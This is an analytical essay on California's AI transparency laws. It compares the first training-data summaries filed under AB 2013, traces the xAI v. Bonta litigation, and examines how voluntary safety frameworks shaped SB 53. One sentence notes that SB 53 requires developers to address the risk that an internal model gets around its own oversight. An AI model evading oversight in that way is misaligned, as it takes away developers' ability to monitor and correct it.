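Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. Even when private evidence is barely better than a coin toss, a cascade has about a 75 per cent chance of starting after two choices. If each person's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, the formula in the review implies that the crowd is right only about 75 per cent of the time. If everyone pooled their evidence, a large crowd would almost never be wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe "fashion leaders", whom others think slightly better informed. When a fashion leader goes first, the second person copies immediately, and the crowd is only as reliable as the leader.

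A large AI developer with expensive lawyers is an obvious fashion leader. A smaller company's counsel might read "high-level" as requiring named sources, but defer to the leader after seeing that it lists only categories. In the basic model, however, everyone wants the same thing. In the invented example, the leader chose low detail because of its lawsuits and had no special knowledge of the law. A follower that copies it mistakes a response to those lawsuits for a legal opinion. Counsel who know about the lawsuits should give the filing less weight.

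Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little information. A small amount of public news can break them, and one official letter rejecting a thin summary might be enough. They are weaker when people can adjust their choices by small amounts, because others can then keep learning something from each choice about the evidence behind it. A company can add detail to a summary line by line, but choosing between naming sources and naming categories is closer to all or nothing.

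Research on boilerplate points to a more durable reason for companies to copy each other's wording. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner studied why corporate contracts use the same standard terms. Their 1996 paper, *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, distinguishes two benefits of using a standard term. Learning benefits come from past use, because the wording is ready, somebody has found the errors, and courts may have interpreted it. Network benefits come from future use, because a ruling on one company's term will help everybody else who has it, and lawyers and investors will remain familiar with it. Their 1997 paper, *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, developed the analysis and added empirical evidence.

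Lawyers also have reasons to prefer standard wording. Clients mostly judge a contract by how it turns out, and a lawyer looks worse when an unusual clause fails than when a standard clause fails for everyone who used it. Kahan and Klausner borrow the term "sharing-the-blame" for this effect. They also suspect that a standard term acts as an anchor. In one experiment they cite, students put the likelihood of nuclear war at 10.8 per cent when first asked whether it was above or below 1 per cent, and at 25.7 per cent when the figure in that question was 90 per cent. A lawyer who starts from a competitor's two-page summary may likewise consider four pages more than enough.

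Kahan and Klausner made no claim about how strong these effects are. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* raises the objection that sophisticated parties can afford to tailor their terms or pay for a move to better ones, but observes that standard terms seem just as common among them. It cites government bonds, which long required every bondholder to agree to certain changes even though many people thought this inefficient.

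A company gets much the same benefits from adopting a common disclosure format, whatever level of detail became common first. Boilerplate therefore preserves a high standard as well as a low one. It could also outlast a cascade of companies copying one another, because lawyers might respond to a critical official letter by adding the missing paragraph and keeping the rest of the document.

### What the cost formula leaves out

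The formula counts only the company's own cost and the legal penalty, but a detailed disclosure can also bring benefits. A developer that markets itself as careful may protect its reputation by publishing more than its rivals, investors may want evidence that it manages its risks, and business customers may refuse to buy a model whose data they cannot assess. In the invented example, after the leader's thin filing, low detail beats medium by only 1.56. A benefit larger than that would lead the typical company to choose medium again, even without a change in the law.

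These motives can also lead companies to disclose less. Investors may prefer that a company reveal nothing a plaintiff could use, and customers who never read the summary will not reward a company for writing a better one.

Treating detail as a single scale from low to full is another simplification, because readers use disclosures for different purposes. A consumer comparing two systems may want a short account in standard categories, while a rights holder needs names. The same summary could be adequate for the consumer and useless to the rights holder, and two judges who disagree about the statute's purpose could reach opposite verdicts on that summary. The "chance of being inadequate" therefore partly reflects disagreement about what the law is for, which more detail will not always resolve.

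### When disclosure drifts downward

Vague wording alone is not enough to predict that companies will disclose little. The typical company in the example would publish everything if the penalty were above 60 instead of 12 and the risks stayed at their original levels. Drift becomes likely when the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of detail and the first companies to file have unusual reasons to say little. Later companies must also read official silence as approval, and customers or investors must give them no reason to do better. If any of these conditions is missing, the first filing may have little effect or may raise the standard.

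On this reasoning, vague wording is more likely to reduce disclosure under AB 2013 than under SB 53, because AB 2013 has no penalty of its own and copyright suits give some developers a strong reason to withhold the information it requires. SB 53's maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company classed as large under the law, so the amount of detail companies disclose under it probably depends more on concern for their reputations than on the fine.

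## What did the first training-data summaries say, and did others copy them?

The first summaries under AB 2013 were short. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 270 words of prose on the company's help site. xAI (2025), which was suing to block the law, put a summary of fewer than 400 words at the end of its safety framework, last updated on 30 December 2025. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, dated its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) 22 December. That statement has twelve numbered headings, one for each item in the statute.

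Anthropic also used a numbered format. Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, criticised the filing but called it the longest from the leading companies and the most detailed on many points. Google posted a brief statement. QuillBot, which makes writing software, turned the statute's items into questions such as "How much data do you use?" on a page called *AI Models and Training Data*.

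The table compares four of the filings. The Anthropic column draws on passages Johnston quoted and on Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a client alert dated 16 January.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Inflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers | Public web pages, third parties, users who opted in, labelling services | Public internet data, third parties, users, contractors | Public, licensed and proprietary datasets |
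| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" | "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" | "4 to 5 petabytes" |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected" | "may include" protected material | Public-domain data and data it has "the necessary rights" to use | Some content "may be protected" |
| Bought or licensed | Data from partners | "commercial arrangements" with third parties | "certain datasets were purchased or licensed" | Some licensed |
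| Personal information | May include it | "incidentally" present | May "incidentally" include it | May "incidentally" include it |
| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Refers readers to system cards | From March 2023, continuing | From 2022, continuing |
| First use | 2021 | No date | Month training began for eight models | 2022 |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes, including for fine-tuning | Yes, with several purposes |

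### Categories in place of datasets

Each of these four companies described its training data as a whole, in categories that would fit the data behind almost any large language model, and none named a dataset. OpenAI's "publicly available data" could mean an encyclopedia, a newspaper's archive or a library of pirated books.

Google's statement is even broader. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that it covers all the company's generative AI services, from advertising and search to YouTube and the Gemini chatbot. Readers cannot tell from such a broad statement which data trained which system.

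At least one law firm had prepared clients to disclose more detail. Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), a questionnaire and template dated 10 November, provides a separate entry for each dataset, with its source or owner, approximate size, months of collection and month of first use. A footnote allows companies with very many datasets to group similar ones, such as all recordings of English speech. Even then, a company would have to give the size of each group, showing roughly how much data came from each kind of source, a breakdown that OpenAI, xAI and Inflection AI did not give.

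### Figures and dates

AB 2013 lets developers state the number of data points in general ranges, and they chose wide ones. OpenAI reported "trillions" of tokens, the small pieces of text, images or sound used in training. That could mean 2 trillion or 900 trillion. A 2023 press report had already put the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 13 trillion, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

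Anthropic's figure of "billions" is probably too low. Johnston estimated that it was off by a factor of ten thousand to a million, and noted that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The size of the error depends on how one reads "billions", but even 999 billion would be only a fifteenth of Llama 3's total.

Inflection AI's figure is narrower but hard to use, because a petabyte measures storage and the statute requires a count. At roughly four bytes per token, 4 petabytes of text would be about a quadrillion tokens, more than sixty times Llama 3's total. The company may have measured everything it stored, including material it filtered out before training.

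xAI was the most specific about dates. It listed the month in which each of eight Grok models began training, although four of them share September 2024. Anthropic told readers that the collection period for public data was in each model's system card. When Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, he found no collection period and no date of first use. Anthropic could evidently supply such dates, since Anthropic (2026) gave March 2024 to July 2026 as the web-crawling period in its EU summary for a later model, Claude Opus 5.

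### Answers that restate the question

When an item asked "whether" something was true, the companies often answered that it might be. OpenAI wrote that its data "may include personal information". Anthropic's answer on aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers with identities removed) was circular and would be true of any dataset. According to Johnston, the company wrote that its datasets may include such information "to the extent such information is present" in web content or acquired datasets.

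Google was more direct on this point. Shen and colleagues quote its statement that some datasets "also include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". A company can therefore answer the question in one sentence without revealing a trade secret. Inflection AI came closest to answering "no", writing that to its knowledge the datasets did not include aggregate consumer information, though some might be there incidentally.

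On copyright, xAI wrote that it had public-domain data and other datasets it had "the necessary rights" to use. It gave this legal conclusion instead of stating whether its datasets included protected material. A reader can guess that the second group includes copyrighted works. Dozens of pending lawsuits concern whether a developer needs permission to train on such works.

The Anthropic litigation shows how much a general answer can leave out. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, the court found that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut them up and scanned them. Johnston complained that the company's AB 2013 filing referred only to web data and commercial suppliers and mentioned neither source of books. How serious the omission is depends on which books Anthropic used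 to train which models, because the company kept some copies without training on them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But the filing gave readers no reason to suspect that the book collection existed.

### Did later filings copy earlier ones?

The filings share some features that the statute did not require. AB 2013 allows companies to name their sources, but all four companies in the table used categories instead. Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI each wrote that their data "incidentally" included personal information, a word that does not appear in the statute's list of items.

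Inflection AI dated its statement 22 December 2025, before the law took effect and before xAI's last update, so the dates don't fit a simple pattern of small companies copying large ones. OpenAI's place in the order is unclear because its help page shows only how many days ago it was updated. The filings also didn't get steadily shorter or fuller. Inflection AI and xAI wrote at similar length a week apart, while OpenAI wrote less than either and Anthropic wrote more.

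Shared legal advice could explain much of the resemblance, since Weil offered clients "sample disclosures" as well as its template. However, following Weil's published template would have meant disclosing more than the leading companies did, so it can't explain why they didn't disclose more. Companies also reuse their own text. For example, Anthropic's description of its "general-purpose web crawler", a program that collects web pages, appears in an earlier company document quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

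Chatbots may also explain similarities between filings. Johnston ran Anthropic's filing through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified the whole document as AI-written. Detectors can be wrong, but he also asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to draft a deliberately vague filing for an imaginary company from the text of the statute. Some of the drafts contained phrases nearly identical to Anthropic's. If many companies draft this way, their filings could become similar even if they don't copy each other or share a lawyer.

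Imitation would be easier to detect in filings from later in 2026, by companies that had time to study the first ones. QuillBot's page could be one of these later filings, but it has no date, and its questions follow the statute so closely that the format is little evidence of copying.

### What advisers made of the first filings

The evidence is better for the next step in Edelman's account, in which advisers turn one company's practice into guidance for others. Goodwin called the OpenAI and Anthropic filings "early guideposts for compliance". It wrote that many developers appeared to have been waiting for the large companies to go first and would probably base their own approaches on what they saw.

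Before any company filed, the same firm had read the law as requiring "detailed information". After the two companies filed, it observed that they had disclosed only general categories, in a way that appeared "designed to satisfy the statute's requirements" while protecting trade secrets. It did not tell clients that the filings were sufficient, and it mentioned waiting for the outcome of litigation as another option. Still, the filings gave the firm an example to cite, which the statute had not provided.

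Goodwin also wrote that other developers had not yet published anything in response to the law, even though the xAI and Inflection AI documents are dated December. Either those pages went online later than their dates or the firm overlooked them. If it overlooked them, being prominent mattered more than being first, and a small company could publish early without becoming a model for others.

The trade press repeated the point within a week. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) called the first filings "likely to set a de facto standard for compliance". The article relied on Goodwin's analysis, so it is weak independent confirmation, but it is good evidence of how an adviser's reading spreads. In July, PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* still used OpenAI and Anthropic as its examples.

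Not all the advice pointed towards copying. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), published in October, summarises an article in which three of the firm's lawyers urged companies to audit where their training data came from. A company that did so would know much more about its own data than the leaders had published about theirs, however much it then chose to disclose.

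### What developers disclosed before the law applied

The leading companies were already saying little about their data before AB 2013 took effect. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first year's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

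Twenty of the 100 indicators concern training data, and several ask for more than AB 2013 does. For public datasets, licensed data and other kinds of source, a company has to name its five largest sources by volume. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no credit for its answer on how it acquires data, which began "We acquire data using most of these industry methods".

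The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed. The researchers replaced or tightened many indicators in 2025 and added companies they had never scored before. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report also fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. But some of the decline was real. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

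The AB 2013 filings may also look alike because OpenAI and Anthropic each followed their existing disclosure habits, in which case neither needed to look at the other's filing. In the index, Wan and colleagues found that the two companies already disclosed much the same things, with Anthropic meeting almost every indicator that OpenAI met and some others. The two companies' California filings also have similar content, with more explanation from Anthropic.

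Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggested that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much better, perhaps because their customers ask about data before buying. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose far more than the AB 2013 filings contain, though IBM may have less to fear from disclosure than a developer facing copyright suits.

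### Are the summaries inadequate, or is the law?

Critics judge the filings by what a reader can learn from them. The law was meant to let consumers compare systems. Someone choosing between ChatGPT and Grok would learn that both companies train on public internet data, users' data and synthetic data. The differences, such as the month Grok 4 began training, are unlikely to affect the choice. Johnston concluded that Anthropic's filing plainly failed the spirit of the law and, in his view, some of its literal requirements.

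Shen and colleagues found that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filings was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. They partly blamed the statute. They distinguished describing data from giving access to it, and argued that different aims need different kinds of disclosure. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company used her drawings needs to be able to submit a work and get a yes or no. AB 2013 requires only descriptions, so even a company that filled in all of Weil's template might not be able to help her. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, also noted that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

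The companies' defenders can point to the bill's history. An early version would have required "a description" of the datasets. Shen and colleagues report that committee amendments reduced this to "a high-level summary" after opponents objected that it would expose trade secrets, and that later changes allowed general ranges for the number of data points. A court could reasonably conclude from these amendments that legislators had chosen to accept less detail.

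Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold names. Goodwin called the choice and treatment of training data a model's "secret recipe", and rivals could try to reproduce it from a detailed list. Copyright owners could use the same list to decide whom to sue. Naming a source could be expensive, since Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over its pirated books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI lawyer urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data.

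These arguments justify leaving out the names of datasets better than they justify the other gaps. xAI published its training dates while arguing in court that the law would destroy its trade secrets, so such dates are unlikely to be very sensitive. Secrecy also doesn't explain why a company would answer a question about consumer information with a sentence that is true by definition. On those items, the literal text of the statute requires more than some companies gave.

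The thin summaries have also come up in the debate over AB 412, a California bill. It would let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had trained on their registered works, and would require the developer to answer within 30 days. Industry groups told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026 that the bill was unnecessary because AB 2013 had already passed. The committee's analysis pointed out that, with only high-level summaries available, an owner still had to sue to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

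### Revisions and enforcement

Little has visibly changed after eleven months of public criticism. Two saved copies of the OpenAI page have identical wording despite different "updated" labels, and the passages match those that Goodwin and Shen and colleagues quoted in January. xAI has since given a narrower figure in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), written for the EU, where it ticked a box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

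California appears not to have brought any public enforcement action under AB 2013 by early December 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been active on AI in other ways. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The department also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, but developers can't tell from such a general statement whether "trillions of tokens" is enough to comply with AB 2013.

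## Have courts treated the first summaries as the standard?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a summary under AB 2013 gives enough detail. The closest case is *X.AI v. Bonta*, in which xAI is trying to stop California's attorney general from enforcing the act. The parties dispute whether California may require the disclosure at all, but both sides have had to take a position on how much the act requires to make their arguments.

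### xAI's complaint and California's reply

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, a day before it last updated its own summary. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that California would be taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the act compelled it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and was too vague to satisfy due process.

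According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI asked in its complaint whether a developer could give "the Internet" as a source or had to name particular sites. In its published summary, xAI listed public internet data without naming a site.

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement while the case continued. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January, argues that the vague wording "forces developers to over-disclose to avoid violating the law". In Calfee and Craswell's model, this can happen when the penalty for narrowly missing the standard is large. But xAI itself had published fewer than 400 words, so it was not an example of over-disclosure.

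California replied that the act does not require companies to disclose trade secrets and gives "sufficient guidance" about what they must publish, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The state could make both arguments without describing an adequate summary. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI later complained that California's response to a court order did not properly disclose whether the state planned any enforcement. That is xAI's account. A clear answer would have given developers some indication of whether the published summaries were enough.

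Contrary to what one would expect, the lawsuit gives xAI a reason to argue that the act requires detailed disclosure, since its secrets are otherwise not at risk, and California a reason to argue that it requires less. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, pointed out that xAI's trade-secret claim would weaken if the attorney general accepted general summaries like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A general description gives less away than a specific recipe, so it is harder to claim as a secret.

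xAI's own summary causes it a similar difficulty. If the summary complies with AB 2013, the company has met its duty without revealing whatever it left out. If the summary falls short, xAI has a stronger trade-secret claim but is already breaking the law.

### The March 2026 order

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The law firm Jones Walker explained in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. He did not declare the act constitutional. On the free-speech claim, he wrote that the company had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

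The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the order at length in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" might not be "the picture of clarity standing alone", but noted that the statute follows it with a "precise list of information". xAI objected that the list is open-ended. Bernal answered that criteria can be legally clear enough without any list of factors, so an incomplete list was probably sufficient.

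xAI also objected that the act defines neither "dataset" nor "data point". Bernal observed that the company used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the word was ambiguous "by industry standards". He declined to decide whether developers must cover systems they license from others, because xAI had not shown that it had any.

This reasoning helps establish which topics a summary must address, but not how much a developer must write about each. A company could write one line or a full page under every heading on the "precise list". To reject the vagueness claim at that stage, Bernal did not have to decide how much detail was required.

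Bernal also left open the meaning of two terms in AB 2013, which refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to datasets used in its "development". He wrote that the meaning would depend on a fuller record, including what legislators intended and the terms' "usage in the industry". Industry usage could widen the duty, because engineers often use "development set" for data that they hold back from training and use to check a model's progress. A list of training sources might omit that data.

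The remark about usage concerns what specialists mean by a technical word, which courts routinely consult specialists about. It doesn't imply that companies may decide how much to disclose. A judge who treated the AB 2013 filings themselves as evidence of what the terms mean would come closer to Edelman's theory, because companies wrote those filings with their own liability in mind. Engineering papers written before the act would be more reliable evidence.

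The passages on speech and vagueness that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces from Bernal's ruling name neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. If Bernal had cited their filings as the normal way to comply, the courts would have reached the last stage of Edelman's process within about two months of the deadline. On trade secrets, press reports point to weaknesses in xAI's own case. Law360 reports that xAI had not shown that the act would affect any trade secrets, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

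The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were "already working to comply". This is the group's claim, not a finding by the judge.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. The company's opening brief in May called his decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the act requires factual information to help consumers choose between models, which it called "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. In its reply brief, xAI argued that competitors could use an incomplete list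 of its sources to work out which data they were missing, as Popular AI reported.

The appeal judges heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Developers still have to publish their summaries while the appeal is pending.

At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI had raised the same issue in March in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supported drug makers in a Supreme Court petition about an Oregon price-disclosure law. An amicus brief is an argument submitted by someone who is not a party to the case. xAI warned that if states may require companies to disclose any product information that narrows the gap in knowledge between buyer and seller, they could make Rolex explain its prices.

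California's easiest answer to xAI is that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, as the state's lawyers have said. Asking for less detail makes the state's power look less unlimited and makes it harder for xAI to identify a secret it would lose. California therefore has a reason to endorse a lenient reading while defending the law, even though it might not choose that reading when enforcing it.

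### How much detail the First Amendment allows

The appeal judges must decide how strictly to review AB 2013. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a ruling against AB 2013 on that basis could endanger nearly all disclosure laws, not just those about AI.

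Bernal used the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a utility advertising case. It requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Some of California's supporters prefer the easier test from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. That test lets a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates free-speech cases, also favours relaxed review and sees no apparent undue burden on xAI, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

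Under *Zauderer*, the main limit on detail is the burden of providing it. Under *Central Hudson*, requiring too little detail can count against a law, as can requiring too much. Bernal wrote that the litigation might demonstrate "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries" for important consumer decisions, or might show that the act goes further than necessary. California can defend a summary with little detail as a modest requirement, but if consumers learn from it only that a model trained on public web pages, the state will struggle to show that the summary advances their interests.

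Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could make a useful judgement from information about training data. But he was considering the information the act calls for, and a consumer may learn much less from the summaries companies have published.

### Does a light burden mean that thin summaries are enough?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, filed an amicus brief on 22 July with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label and disputed xAI's claim of economic devastation. They argued that developers already track such information and publish it in model cards. They also pointed out that xAI, recently valued at $250 billion, was still in business after making its AB 2013 disclosure.

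The argument from model cards is weaker than it looks. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cited four cards in its brief, including the one for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Tyler Johnston had found neither a collection period nor a date of first use. The brief also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index's finding that companies are least open about the area that includes training data. If developers already published everything AB 2013 requires, the act would achieve little.

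The brief's argument from xAI's survival assumes that xAI's summary, which has fewer than 400 words, is roughly what the act requires. If AB 2013 required named sources, the fact that publishing this summary did not ruin xAI would reveal almost nothing about the burden of compliance. Yet the brief says only that xAI made the summary "pursuant to" the act, never that the summary is adequate.

The benefits that the brief describes depend on fuller disclosure. It says that parents care whether a chatbot trained on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material. To check, a parent would need the names of the datasets, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI named none in their summaries. The brief also describes a medical imaging model that trained only on data from patients above a certain age and misses disease in younger ones. A summary that described the training data only as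 "trillions of tokens" would not alert a doctor to that problem.

Another group of supporters, made up of AI researchers and two organisations, gave more weight to what readers need. They argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They warned that withholding this information can hide illegal material or benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. The published summaries are too general to reveal either problem.

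Arguing that the burden is light is therefore not a legal concession that thin summaries are enough. Legal Advocates is not a party, so its arguments do not bind California. The state argues that developers need not reveal trade secrets, but it can still demand missing dates or a clear answer about consumer information. It would have more trouble demanding a list of named datasets, because the developer could quote the state's briefs in response. Courts sometimes stop a litigant who won with one argument from later adopting the opposite one, although they are reluctant to do this to governments.

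California could also show that the burden is bearable by citing IBM's high score on the transparency index instead of the thinnest examples. This would help defend the act without implying that xAI's summary was good enough.

### When common practice is too low

If almost every developer publishes a thin summary, a court could still find them all inadequate. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, is the usual authority for rejecting common practice as the legal standard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages", and noted that reliable radio sets were available at small cost.

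Hand was deciding a negligence case, in which courts determine what care requires. But a court applying AB 2013 has to work from the legislature's words, and a company facing a penalty can object that those words gave it no fair warning. Where the words are clear, Hand's principle is easy to apply. The act requires developers to disclose the dates datasets were first used, so a developer that omits those dates cannot defend itself by showing that others omitted them too.

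The principle is harder to apply to "high-level". A court could consider the aim of letting consumers compare systems, which favours more detail, or the amendments that replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary", which favour less. If neither settles the matter, the summaries that companies have published without challenge may be the most concrete evidence of what the term requires. Hand's point that radios were cheap also helps less here, because naming sources may expose a developer to lawsuits.

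Neither Bernal nor the Ninth Circuit can settle the question for good, because a federal court's reading of a California statute does not bind California courts. The question would probably reach a state judge in a suit under the Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce AB 2013, according to Popular AI. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. A reader whose only complaint is that a summary was too vague would struggle to show that.

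## Did developers' voluntary safety frameworks become the legal minimum?

AB 2013 required a kind of document that few companies had published before. SB 53 covered safety frameworks, which the leading developers had already been publishing for up to two years, so California's legislators could read them before deciding what to make compulsory. They could have required the strongest commitments any company had made, the features most frameworks shared, or only what the weakest framework offered.

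### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea earlier that year. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* describes the policy as conditional commitments to strengthen Anthropic's safeguards once a model exceeded certain levels of ability. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

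By August 2024 the three frameworks had much in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that the companies planned to test their models during training, before deployment and afterwards, and intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Each framework also used capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection.

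At the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not.

The findings in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) call the major developers' frameworks "an industry best practice", though the legislature also gave uneven reporting as a reason to act. Anthropic endorsed the bill and wrote that it formalised "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". In the trade press, Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* similarly remarked that the requirements "aren't exactly groundbreaking".

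### Which parts of the frameworks became law?

METR counted nine common elements in the twelve frameworks. The table lists them beside the ten topics that SB 53 requires a framework to cover.

| Topic in SB 53 | Closest element in METR's count | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Mitigations | Deployment mitigations | 12 |
| Security of model weights | Security of model weights | 11 |
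| Updating the framework | Update policy | 12 |
| Internal governance; use of third parties | Accountability, internal or external | 12 |
| Reviewing safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Conditions for halting deployment (partial match) | 9 |
| Standards and best practices | None | – |
| Responding to safety incidents | None | – |
| Risks from internal use | None | – |
| None | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
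| None | Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| None | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |

SB 53 requires more than the least demanding voluntary frameworks contained. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, so their frameworks would have missed a required topic if the law had applied to them.

SB 53 required more on safety incidents than several large companies had written into their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the same twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere 10 per cent or less for their incident escalation procedures. The law also requires developers to explain how they manage risks from models used only inside the company,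 including the risk that a model gets around its own oversight.

Most of the voluntary frameworks set conditions for stopping a release or halting development, but SB 53 does not require them. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A developer could respond by describing a review that cannot stop the release.

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. It said developers only had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The analysis also lists what legislators had removed to satisfy opponents. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030, made companies publish their assessments of internal use, and allowed fines of up to $10 million.

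Without the audits, the law requires less outside checking than some companies had already promised. G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework, and Anthropic had committed to reviews about once a year. The legislature adopted the headings that most frameworks shared, added a few, and let each company decide how much to promise under each.

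Large developers must comply with the safety frameworks they write, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove detail that its safety staff might want to keep.

### The system-card clause

Developers were also publishing system cards before SB 53. Under the act, a developer meets its duty to publish a transparency report if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". This is a narrow safe harbour, a provision that treats a company as compliant if it does one specified thing.

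The clause specifies where the information may appear but leaves open how much is enough. A large developer's card must still contain every summary the act requires, and even a long card would fall short if it omitted one.

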